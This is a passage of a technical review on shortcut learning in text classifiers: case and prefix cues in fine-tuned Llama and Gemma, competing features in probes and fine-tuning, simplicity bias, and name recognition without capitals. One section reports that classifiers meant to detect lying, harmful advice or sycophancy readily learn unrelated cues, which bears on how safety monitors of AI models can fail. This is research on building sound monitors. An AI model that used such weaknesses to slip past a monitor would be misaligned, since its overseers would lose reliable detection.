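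The comparison of case and prefix supports this view, but other figures in the paper do not fit it well. In the repair runs, Llama had the higher value for letter case, yet it kept more of its accuracy than Gemma. In the plots of values during training, Gemma's values are higher (about 0.31 to 0.34, against about 0.255 to 0.275 for Llama), yet Gemma kept more accuracy in the runs with 2,000 examples. The higher value thus went with the smaller loss both times. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a developer could not have used the measure to tell which model would lose more accuracy.

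In the plots, the speaker prefix also lies between roughly 0.08 and 0.15, far above its final values in the repair runs. A third cue, the number of words two sentences share in a text inference task, lies between roughly 0.06 and 0.15. These ranges overlap, although Singh's repair raised accuracy by 10 points for shared words and not at all for the prefix. Even when the prefix's final value was below 0.01, a gap of 11.5 to 14 points remained, so a value near zero does not mean that a classifier is safe.

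### Penalising the overlap

To fix the problem, Singh added the measure to the training objective as a penalty, so that fine-tuning has to reduce errors while keeping the label and cue directions apart. The comparison also included Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains a classifier in the ordinary way, then trains a second one with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first classifier follows a cue, its errors should be mostly examples where the cue is misleading, so the method can be used without knowing the cue in advance.

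The table gives accuracy without the cue after training at a ratio of 99%.

| Cue | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Letter case | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
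| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

For letter case, the penalty reduced the entanglement measure to 0.0738 in Llama and 0.0542 in Gemma. Without the cue, accuracy was still 20.3 points lower in Llama and 27.3 points lower in Gemma than with it. Separating the directions of two linear probes evidently does not stop a classifier from using the cue, perhaps because the model can combine its activations in ways that a linear probe misses. Singh lists this as a limitation of the method.

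All four gains, on two models and two tasks, are exactly 10.0 points. With a few thousand test examples, random variation alone would usually make such gains differ by about a point. This could be a coincidence, but someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the size of the effect.

Just Train Twice failed on letter case because the first round of training left too few errors. Llama mislabeled only 7 of the 10,000 examples after that round. A classifier that followed case alone would have mislabeled all of the roughly 50 lowercase negatives, so Llama labeled at least about 43 of them correctly. It did much worse on new sentences. If it recognised nearly all positive sentences, as the odds suggest, its accuracy of 69.6% means that it recognised only about 39% of new lowercase negatives. This suggests that Llama had memorised many of the exceptions, as the linear classifier of Puli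 and colleagues did with its random noise. The memorised examples were not errors, so the second round gave them no extra weight.

The method still helped little when it had more errors to work with. With shared words as the cue, it had 92 errors to work with in Llama and 291 in Gemma, and accuracy rose by 1.4 and 0.3 points. Singh writes that the method often did worse than ordinary training, but in the table it did so in only one of six comparisons. With the speaker prefix as the cue, it had the best score for both models.

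The penalty needs a label for the cue on every training example, so it works only for a cue the developer has already identified. A developer who knows that the cue is letter case can more simply convert all text to lowercase before training. This removes the cue completely, with little loss of accuracy. Powalski and Stanisławek trained a version of RoBERTa and tested it on eight GLUE tasks. Lowercasing the training and test text reduced its average score from 82.87 to 82.31. On SST, where the text was already lowercase, accuracy was 94.04% before and 94.15% after. The conversion has to happen before training. Lowercasing only the new inputs would change nothing in Singh's clean test, since those sentences are already lowercase. Shared words have no such simple fix, so a penalty could be more useful for them.

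### Letter case as a cue in other experiments

Text in capitals is somewhat harder for a language model to use. When Powalski and Stanisławek converted the SST sentences to capitals for both training and testing, RoBERTa's accuracy fell five points, to 89.11%. They suspect this happened because the tokenizer splits words in capitals into more pieces and because RoBERTa's original training included little text in capitals. But that loss is much smaller than the collapse Singh found, and the clean sentences in Singh's test were not in capitals, so the collapse came from the link between case and label.

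Language models also respond to case before any fine-tuning. Dillitzer and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. Capitalising a phrase within lowercase text increased the attention it received in all seven of the tested models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. These included the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which Singh used. This may make case an easy cue to pick up, though Singh capitalised whole sentences, so no phrase stood out from its surroundings.

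*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether RoBERTa models classify sentences by letter case or by grammar. In one task, the label depended on whether a sentence contained an irregular past-tense verb such as "slept". In the training data, only the sentences with such verbs were in title case, Written Like This. The models were then tested on sentences where verb and case disagreed. Across the grammatical tasks, they relied strongly on case. In the verb task, however, the standard RoBERTa (pretrained on about 30 billion words) switched to the verb once case pointed to the wrong label in 0.1% of the training data, or 10 examples in 10,000. Versions that the researchers had pretrained on 100 million or a billion words needed 1%.

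Singh's larger training set had about five times as many exceptions, and the classifiers still relied heavily on case. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiment, the verb always determined the label, whereas the wording of a review only suggests it. They also included both kinds of exception, title-case sentences without an irregular verb and normal-case sentences with one. Singh's exceptions were all lowercase negatives, and no positive sentence was in capitals.

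Without fine-tuning, language models can ignore case almost entirely in sentiment tasks. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 a prompt with 16 labeled reviews from which to infer the labeling rule. In all 16, the label matched both the review's sentiment and whether it contained a word in full capitals. On 1,200 new reviews where the two rules gave different labels, the original GPT-3 went by sentiment 92.0% of the time and a version trained to follow instructions 98.4%. When the researchers changed half of the examples to show that capitals decided the label, the instruction-trained version still went by sentiment 56.2% of the time.

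The same models had no such preference when the intended feature was toxicity, meaning whether an online comment is abusive or otherwise harmful. When toxicity and capitalisation pointed to different labels, the original GPT-3 followed capitalisation 67.6% of the time and the instruction-trained version 51.2%. With an added instruction to judge toxicity, the figures were 70.0% and 36.2%. How much a model relies on case therefore depends on the other feature it could use, and models seem to favour sentiment unusually strongly. That makes Singh's result more striking, although the two setups differ in many ways. One capitalised word is a weaker cue than a sentence entirely in capitals, and a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning adjusts them over thousands of examples.

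Researchers have disagreed about whether cues this simple affect large models. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, consider added words and punctuation marks too obvious to affect sophisticated language models, but they found a large effect in BERT, a much smaller and older model. They added "honestly" to short texts labeled with one of four emotions. It appeared in none of the neutral texts, all of the excited ones, and some of the texts for each of the other two emotions. BERT's accuracy was 91.4% when the test data followed this pattern and 20.3% when the pattern was reversed. Their version of BERT converts all text to lowercase, so Singh's cue could not have affected it. Singh's experiment shows that an equally obvious cue can mislead newer models with about a billion parameters, but it does not test whether larger models would resist the cue after the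 same fine-tuning.

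## Which of two cues a classifier learns

Singh's training data always included a few lowercase negative reviews, so case did not always match sentiment. Without such exceptions, the two-feature model does not determine which feature a classifier will follow. If words and case both match the label in every training message, they get equal weights, and a new message in which they point to different labels scores exactly zero, though real classifiers are rarely so evenly balanced.

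A 2026 experiment tested 37 features of text against each other to find out which ones classifiers tend to learn. The features included whether a passage is in all capitals, which language it is in, and whether it contains false claims.

### Spanish code against English prose

Each experiment set two cues against each other, using four kinds of text, one for each combination. In one experiment, the cues were language (Spanish or English) and type of text (code or prose). The researchers trained a classifier to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. Either cue alone separates the training texts perfectly, but the two cues give opposite answers on all the test passages. The fine-tuned language model classified them by language.

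The classifier would therefore be wrong on these passages if it were used to detect code, and its overall accuracy would be 50% if all four kinds of text were equally common.

The 37 features form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build grids for 663 of them. They ran each grid in both directions (here, the second contest was English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. Another language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and a third checked that each passage had the right features. A short program applied mechanical changes such as full capitals.

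The researchers trained classifiers in two main ways. In one, they fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights, using a prompt that asked for X or Y without explaining the categories. In the other, they left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations, averaged over all the tokens in a passage.

### One strength per feature

The result of a contest between two cues is a margin in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds the classifier gives an answer. Suppose it gives odds of 400 to 1 for X on Spanish prose and 55 to 1 for Y on English code, where X and Y are the answers that match the language. The log-odds in favour of language are 6.0 and 4.0, so the margin in favour of language is their average, 5.0.

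The researchers then looked for a single number for each feature, its strength, such that

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the expected result. To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the other pairs and predicted the winner of the omitted pair.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe on averaged activations |
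|---|---|---|
| Correct winner for the missing pair | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A wins against B and B against C, A wins against C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with results from four other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The second row would be about 50% if the winning feature in each pair were random. A feature's strength therefore depends little on the feature it is paired with. It does depend on the training method, since the rankings from fine-tuning and probing had a correlation of only 0.63.

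Language and leetspeak (writing with digits in place of some letters, as in "h3ll0") were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect one of these four could therefore learn almost any other feature that happens to match the labels instead. All four became stronger when the researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model, but only harmful advice became much stronger.

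The researcher who wrote up the experiment acknowledges weaknesses in the evidence. People designed the experiments, but AI systems carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but that the overall account is about 80% likely to be correct. The researcher worried most about the passages having been produced automatically. Some checks were reassuring, since differences in length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winners at or barely above chance.

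### Why a probe follows the larger movement

A short calculation explains most of the probe results. Suppose changing English to Spanish moves the averaged activations by the vector 2a, and changing prose to code moves them by the vector 2b. Measured from the average of all four kinds of text, Spanish code is then at a + b, Spanish prose at a − b, English code at −a + b, and English prose at −a − b.

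The probe sees only Spanish code and English prose in training. A simple probe uses the direction from the center of one class to the center of the other, w = 2(a + b), and scores each passage by its position along that direction. For Spanish prose, the score is

2(a + b) · (a − b) = 2‖a‖² − 2‖b‖².

The terms that mix a and b cancel. Whenever language moves the activations further than code does, the score is positive and the classifier puts the passage in X with the Spanish code. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign. As in the formula for strengths, the margin is the difference between two numbers that each depend on one feature.

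The table gives the scores if a has length 3, b has length 2 and the two are perpendicular.

| Passage | Position | Score | Category by language | Category by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | a + b | 26 | X | X |
| Spanish prose | a − b | 10 | X | Y |
| English code | −a + b | −10 | Y | X |
| English prose | −a − b | −26 | Y | Y |

The probe responds to both features, but with a threshold of zero its predictions depend only on language. As a code detector, it has 50% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75, the same as the score 4S + Z in the earlier example where case varied at random.

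The calculation is exact for a probe that assigns each passage to the nearest class center, and approximate for the probes in the experiment, which used logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights. It also assumes that the effects of the two features add up. Even so, the measured strengths of full capitals, leetspeak and a random string planted once in a passage were all close to what the calculation predicts from their effects on the averaged activations.

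Averaging over tokens gives an advantage to features that run through the whole text. Capitals change nearly every token. If a planted word affected only one token out of 150, averaging would reduce its effect to 1/150 of its size. The planted word also affects later tokens, so the actual reduction is smaller. Layout and other formatting can also be spread through a text, which may help explain why probes have picked up format in existing datasets.

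Which cue the classifier learns also depends on the layer. The language cue was strong in the early layers and strongest in the late ones, but much weaker in the middle. The other cue, whether a passage argues for a position, showed the opposite pattern.

### Why fine-tuning gives different winners

Nine of the 37 features were marks inserted by a program, such as capitals, leetspeak and planted words. Many of these were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the averaged activations would suggest. The researchers could not establish the cause, but a likely one is that attention lets a fine-tuned model find one telling token and ignore the rest of the passage, so a cue can be useful without being spread through the text. Consistent with this, activations at the final token, where the model is about to answer, predicted the fine-tuning strengths better than the averages did, with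 a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.63.

Fine-tuning also produced results that can't be described by giving each feature a single strength. The model learned mood when it was trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when it was trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. The calculation for probes rules out such a reversal. Training on the other diagonal changes w to 2(a − b), and the score for Spanish code is then 2(a − b) · (a + b), which is again 2‖a‖² − 2‖b‖². The probes showed almost no reversals.

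Fine-tuning changes the activations, so the outcome also depends on how quickly the network learns to use each feature. Three older lines of research deal with this, mostly in networks trained from scratch.

### Simplicity bias

Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. If all positive examples have a high value on some input and all negative ones a low value, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the input, it needs six.

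In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph below it. Images with a zero always had a car, and images with a one always had a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs did not change their outputs, but randomly replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were also a useful cue.

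The digit was still the better predictor in that experiment, so Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that was less predictive than the complex ones. Their artificial data had one input that allowed 95% accuracy with a single cut, and 49 others that each allowed 100% accuracy with six cuts. Networks trained on all 50 inputs scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. When the researchers randomised the simple input, accuracy fell to just under 50%. The same networks could reach 100% when trained without the simple input, so they were able to learn the complex inputs.

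In Li's two-feature model, by contrast, both features are single numbers that a linear classifier can use directly, and training favours whichever is right more often. When the more accurate feature is harder to extract, a network may learn the less accurate one instead. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this effect for a network with one hidden layer, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of simplicity bias for such networks.

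Some cues need equally simple boundaries but still differ in strength, so a simple boundary can't be the whole explanation. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on data where two of three features (colour, shape and texture) both predicted the label perfectly. They checked how well they could read each feature from the network's activations. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. In some layers, the less readable of the two predictive features was harder to read than in an untrained network.

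### Gradient starvation

A network can stop learning one feature because another already classifies the training examples correctly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation to describe how common features crowd out rare but informative ones. This happens because the usual training loss flattens as the margin grows. Each example pushes the weights with a force of 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once capitals alone give a complaint a margin of 5, that message pushes the network to learn from its words about 1/75 as strongly as it did at the start.

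Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary. The researchers then moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, and trained a new network. It used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points, even though a curved one would have left much more room. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change the result.

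Pezeshki and colleagues also defined starvation formally. Each feature has a strength, which measures how much it contributes to the network's outputs across the training data. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features have unequal strengths and some examples contain both. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly, and features that are only weakly linked.

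Their proposed fix, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. It resembles the change that Puli and colleagues made to discourage large margins. The main test used handwritten digits coloured red or green and labelled "below 5" or "5 or above". Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but 10% in the test data. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%.

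Ordinary training could have failed even without starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour was the better guide in training, and a classifier with no preference for easy features would have followed it too. The test on blank images with only a colour is more informative. Both networks scored 9.4% on it. The repaired network had learned the colour cue just as well, but it had also learned shape and was less confident about colour, so shape could decide the answer when a digit was present. However, the researchers used the test conditions to choose their settings, which someone who didn't know about the shift couldn't have done.

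### Availability and predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that what Pezeshki and colleagues call strength combines two things: predictivity, which is how often a feature indicates the right label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. Hermann's team built artificial data in which they could vary the two separately. The intended feature was right 90% of the time, and they made the cue more available by multiplying its size in the input.

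The researchers compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied too heavily on the larger one. If the difference in size was big enough, they preferred the larger cue even when it was right less often. At a size ratio of 64, networks were biased towards a larger cue that was right 85% of the time, and deeper networks were more biased. In images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, the network similarly favoured the shape that covered more pixels.

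Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the hidden units are linear, the relative size of the features does not bias the network toward either one. Modern networks typically use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. With these units, the feature with the larger product a·μ has more influence, where a is the feature's size and μ rises with its predictivity. For a feature that is right 90% of the time, μ is 1.28, and for one that is right 85% of the time, it is 1.04. In this approximation, the weaker predictor has more influence once it is about 24% larger.

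The probes are linear and still follow the larger feature, which is consistent with the result for linear networks because the training data differed. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the features sometimes pointed to different labels, which gave a linear classifier evidence about how to weigh them. In the text contests, both features predicted the label perfectly during training, so there was no such evidence and the penalty on large weights decided the outcome. Since the two features were equally predictive, their strengths measure only availability.

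The older explanations agree that training favours whatever reduces the loss soonest, but they define an easy feature differently. One counts the straight pieces needed to separate the classes, and the other, availability, takes into account how much of the input a feature covers. Full capitals are easy by both definitions. The count describes the digits and photographs well, but it doesn't explain why a planted word is much harder for a probe to use than full capitals, since a single cut could separate the classes in both cases. Availability can explain the difference, because a planted word covers much less of the input.

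### How the training procedure affects the choice

More recent theory suggests that the choice between features can change during training. Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits and found that it learned colour quickly and relied mainly on the digit only later. They proved that networks first learn the features that account for more of the variation in the data. In their analysis, training favours the cue when each update is computed from the whole training set, and the intended feature when it is computed from small random batches. Smaller batches also reduced shortcut bias in their experiments, which measured it by comparing pairs of inputs. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias, although the noise contained no information about the label. The proofs assume that separate parts of the network already handle each feature, so it is unclear how far they apply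 to fine-tuned language models.

Another approach is to train a model to generate the input from the label, as Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) did in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Their model classifies a text by choosing the label under which the text is most probable. An ordinary classifier estimates the label from the input and can stop learning once a cue has reduced its loss, but the generative model has to predict every token, so it cannot ignore the wording. On a collection of online comments, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4% for the group with the worst results, but fell from 90.6% to 79.8% on ordinary test data. The method might still fail when a cue such as capitals affects every token, because the model adds up evidence over the whole text.

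### Naming the feature and adding counterexamples

In the text contests, the researchers tried several ways to make a classifier learn the weaker feature, including describing that feature in the prompt and telling the model to ignore everything else. This instruction moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in most cases, including most of those where that feature had been losing. With the 27-billion-parameter model, it worked even for lying. The probe on averaged activations barely changed, even when the instruction came before the passage. Naming a feature seems to affect the model's answers more than its representation of the passage.

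Making the weaker feature more pronounced also affected fine-tuning more than probes. For example, the researchers rewrote lying passages so that every sentence was blatantly false. Such changes moved the margin by an average of 3.7 in fine-tuning and 0.22 for probes, and changed the winner in only one of 663 probe contests. A passage about ocean tides that contained only false sentences still got the label for a flat tone, with odds of about 270 to 1.

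The researchers also tried a more direct method, adding counterexamples from the two missing kinds of text. They labeled these passages by the weaker feature, so Spanish prose went into Y and English code into X. For both fine-tuning and probes, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training data.

The gradient formula suggests why. Suppose a linear classifier relies only on the cue. The cue is right in N training examples and wrong in n counterexamples, while the intended feature is always right. Training increases the weight of the cue until the push from the counterexamples balances the push from all the other examples. At that point, the total push towards the intended feature over one pass through the data is

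2nN/(N + n).

With 10 counterexamples, the push is 19.8 if N is 990 and 19.98 if N is 9,990. Ten times as much ordinary data makes almost no difference, but doubling the counterexamples to 20 would nearly double the push. A developer can therefore improve the classifier by collecting more examples that don't match the cue, without throwing away those that do.

If the intended feature is sometimes wrong, as the wording of a film review can be, the share still matters because it determines how strong the evidence from the cue is. Singh's results partly fit both points. With five times as many exceptions at the same ratio, Llama's accuracy on clean sentences rose close to the limit set by the odds, but Gemma's hardly changed.

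The researchers also tried adding only one of the two missing kinds of text, such as English code labeled X, and tested the classifier on the other, Spanish prose. For nearly every pair of features, the classifier shifted towards the intended one, usually by a margin of 10 to 20, and it classified the remaining kind of text correctly in 69% of cases. The training data doesn't guarantee this result. The rule "X if the passage is code" fits all three kinds of text, but so does "X if the passage is code or in Spanish", which misclassifies Spanish prose.

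The method failed consistently when the cue was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7. Most of these failures involved lying and other behaviours that matter for safety. The method also had almost no effect when the cue changed the whole text, as leetspeak does. For cues like that, using examples of both missing kinds is safer.

### Near ties

Fine-tuning often failed completely when the two features were of similar strength, even though a small push might seem enough to favour the intended one. In about 40% of these runs, the model learned neither feature and gave the same answer to nearly every passage, with high confidence and accuracy at chance.

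This failure is easier to notice than reliance on a cue, because accuracy is 50% even on a balanced test set from the training source. Other near ties produced a working classifier, but retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature it followed. When two features are nearly tied, one training run is therefore weak evidence of what the next will learn.

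## Name recognition on text without capital letters

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the case cue, but in name recognition it comes from ordinary spelling. Name recognition, which researchers call named entity recognition, is the task of marking the names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, place and organisation. English writers capitalise names and few other words, so a capital letter is good evidence of a name. That evidence disappears when people type messages without capitals, and speech recognition and machine translation systems have traditionally produced text without them too.

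### Scores with and without capitals

In 2019, two teams trained recognisers on ordinary text and then removed the capitals from the test sentences. Both used CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text with four types of name. Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, combined a neural network with ELMo, a language model from 2018. F1 was 92.45 on the original sentences and 34.46 on the lowercase ones. (Papers on this task give F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a name counts as correct only if the recogniser gets both its exact words and its type right.)

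In *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019) tested three recognisers on lowercase text and on text in full capitals. They also used OntoNotes, a collection about five times as large with more kinds of writing.

| Recogniser | Data | Original text | Lowercase | Full capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | CoNLL-2003 | 89.2 | 57.8 | 75.2 |
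| Neural network | CoNLL-2003 | 90.8 | 0.4 | 52.3 |
| Neural network with ELMo | CoNLL-2003 | 92.0 | 34.8 | 71.6 |
| Linear model | OntoNotes | 81.7 | 37.4 | 15.1 |
| Neural network | OntoNotes | 87.6 | 38.9 | 15.5 |
| Neural network with ELMo | OntoNotes | 88.7 | 66.6 | 48.9 |

ELMo's score on lowercase text is within half a point of Mayhew and colleagues' score. All three recognisers did better on full capitals than on lowercase on CoNLL-2003, but worse on OntoNotes. The training text probably explains the CoNLL-2003 result, because it includes headlines, bylines and sports results in capitals, so the recognisers had already seen names written that way.

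*Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) describes a test on US aviation records, which are in capitals by default. The name finder in NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit, found no names in a lowercase copy of the records. It found names in the capitalised version but labelled them all as organisations.

### Chance in a task with few names

Random guessing scores far below 50% on name recognition, because most words are not names and each name has several possible types. Suppose a text of 100 words contains ten one-word names, each belonging to one of four types. Marking every word as a name and picking its type at random gets 2.5 names right on average. The F1 is then 2 × 2.5/(100 + 10) = 0.045, or 4.5 on the usual 100-point scale. Marking fewer words at random lowers it.

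By this standard, a score of 34.46 is far above chance, but 0.4 is not. Bodapati and colleagues' network had probably stopped marking names almost entirely. Few lowercase words in its training data were part of names, so lowercase text resembled text without names. A recogniser that marks nothing has an F1 of 0, but its accuracy in the example would be 90%, because 90 of the 100 words are not names.

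Lowercase text still contains most of the information needed to find names. In "she flew to ohio on monday", "flew to" suggests a place comes next. When Mayhew and colleagues trained the same kind of recogniser on lowercase text, it scored 89.32 on lowercase sentences. So about 3.1 points of the original 58.0-point drop reflect information that only the capitals supplied. The other 54.9 points are avoidable, because they come from training on text in which lowercase nearly always meant "not a name".

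Mayhew and colleagues found a smaller drop in part-of-speech tagging, where a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Accuracy fell from 97.85% to 88.66%. Capitals help the program tell proper nouns from other nouns, which had separate labels, but matter much less for verbs or prepositions.

### Capital letters in German

German capitalises all nouns, so it can be used to test whether recognisers depend less on capitals when capitals are a weaker sign of a name. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) compared German with English and Czech. On fully lowercase text, F1 fell from 82.65 to 73.61 in German, but from 91.68 to 49.01 and from 83.07 to 50.69 in the other two languages. The 91.68 is presumably the English score, since other recognisers also score about 92 on the same English data, and the Czech task has 46 types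 of name.

The researchers attribute the difference to capitalisation rules. Most capitalised words in English and Czech are names, while in German many are ordinary nouns. This explanation would fit the two-feature model, in which training favours cues that predict the label better.

But Bodapati and colleagues' recognisers failed almost completely on the same German data when it had no capitals. The table shows the scores of their neural network without ELMo. The last column gives its scores after they retrained it on lowercase text.

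| Language | Original text | Lowercase | Lowercase, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.8 | 0.4 | 85.7 |
| Spanish | 85.4 | 1.0 | 77.8 |
| Dutch | 87.3 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| German | 79.5 | 6.5 | 69.8 |

Even after retraining, the network scored 9.7 points lower without capitals in German and 5.1 points lower in English, so capitals helped it more in German.

One reason could be that a capital is weaker evidence for a name in German than in English, but a lowercase letter is equally strong evidence against one in both. Suppose that in 100 words of either language, ten belong to names and all ten have capitals. Five other words have capitals in English, and 25 do in German. A capitalised word then belongs to a name 67% of the time in English but only 29% in German. A lowercase word never belongs to a name in either language, so lowercasing the text is equally misleading in both.

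This explains the collapse in German but not the mild drop that Náplava and colleagues found. Both teams used the same data, so the difference must come from the recognisers. Recognisers may well rely more on capitals when capitals are more informative, but the German results are weak evidence for this.

### Three repairs and their costs

Developers can lowercase all text, in training and in use. They can also run the text through a truecaser, a program that restores missing capitals, or train the recogniser on both normally capitalised and lowercased text. Mayhew and colleagues compared versions of all three.

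| Repair | F1 on original text | F1 on lowercase text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.45 | 34.46 |
| Lowercase everything | 89.32 | 89.32 |
| Restore capitals in the test text only | 82.93 | 82.93 |
| Restore capitals in training and test text | 90.25 | 90.25 |
| Train on the original text plus a lowercase copy | 91.67 | 89.31 |
| Lowercase a random half of the training sentences | 91.68 | 89.05 |

Lowercasing all text lowers the score on ordinary text by 3.1 points because it removes a useful clue. Restoring capitals in the test text alone causes an even larger drop. The truecaser was trained on Wikipedia, where its word-level F1 was 93.01, but it scored only 77.35 on the CoNLL-2003 test text. Headlines and sports tables have their own capitalisation conventions, which a truecaser cannot recover from lowercase text. As a result, the recogniser was tested on capitals in a different style from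 those in its training text. Running the training text through the same truecaser removed this mismatch and gave the best score on lowercase text, so this method suits developers who know that all new text will lack capitals.

Training on both ordinary and lowercase text worked best when the capitalisation of the input was unknown or mixed. The recogniser learns from the lowercase sentences that lowercase words can be names, but it can still use capitals where they appear. Its score on ordinary text fell by only 0.8 points. Adding a lowercase copy of the training data doubles its size, but converting half of the sentences to lowercase worked nearly as well and keeps the size the same.

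Bodapati and colleagues tripled the training data by adding copies in lowercase and in full capitals. Their network without ELMo then scored 90.4 on original English text, 85.3 on lowercase and 83.8 on capitals. Scores on ordinary text fell more in Dutch (2.5 points) and German (2.7 points) than in English. They could not train the linear model on the enlarged OntoNotes data even with 512 gigabytes of memory.

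Both teams also tested their recognisers on tweets, where capitals are unreliable but often correct. Mayhew and colleagues scored only whether a recogniser found the names, ignoring their types. Training on both forms raised F1 from 58.63 to 66.14, while lowercasing everything reduced it to 53.13. In Bodapati and colleagues' test, training on all the forms added 3.0 to 3.8 points. Their unrepaired network missed the state in "OHIO IS STUPID I HATE IT", although "Ohio" occurs fifteen times in the training data. The network that lowercased everything found Ohio but missed "Raging Waters", a place name in another tweet. The unrepaired network recognised that name from its capitals.

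### A reproduction with a smaller drop

Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala (2021), in *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"*, repeated Mayhew and colleagues' experiments with their own code. Lowercasing half of the training sentences again gave the best average over original and lowercase text, 90.19. Adding a full lowercase copy to the training data gave 89.38, slightly below the 89.72 from lowercasing everything.

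However, they did not reproduce the size of the original drop. Without any repair, F1 fell by 9 points, from 90.63 to 81.47, instead of by 58. Their network followed the same published design as the one that fell to 0.4 in Bodapati and colleagues' test. Implementation details therefore seem to matter a great deal, and a single score on lowercase text is weak evidence about recognisers in general.

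One possible cause is the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. Kuster and colleagues used GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, and left out ELMo. If their GloVe vectors covered only lowercase words, as Mayhew and colleagues' did, then "Ohio" and "ohio" had the same vector, and only the part of the network that reads individual letters could distinguish them. But GloVe brought no such benefit in their part-of-speech experiments, where average accuracy over original and lowercase text, without repair, was 91.01% with GloVe and 92.78% with ELMo. The researchers had no firm explanation, but suggested that recognisers trained on ordinary text may be highly unstable on lowercase text.

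The improvement on tweets did not replicate either. F1 was 33.24 without repair, 32.94 with half of the training sentences in lowercase and 31.31 with a full lowercase copy. All three scores are far below the original ones, so something else probably differed between the two setups. The evidence for training on both forms is therefore stronger for deliberately lowercased text than for naturally messy text.

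### Current language models

Today's language models can recognise names without fine-tuning. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, included up to 500 labelled sentences in the prompts of models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In nearly all cases, the models matched or beat a version of BERT fine-tuned on the full training set. These models were not fine-tuned on thousands of correctly capitalised names, but they could have learned to link capitals with names during their original training.

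In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested how small changes of case affect name recognition in eight models. A typical edit changed "Battlefield 3" to "battlefield 3" or put one word of a name in capitals. They measured the average absolute change in each sentence's F1. For example, the result is 5 if F1 changes from 100 to 50, or from 50 to 100, in one sentence out of ten and stays the same in the others. The last column gives the average over 17 kinds of edit, including changes to spelling, grammar and style.

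| Model | Case edits | All kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| GPT-2 | 19.3 | 8.6 |
| T5 | 13.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11.3 | 7.5 |
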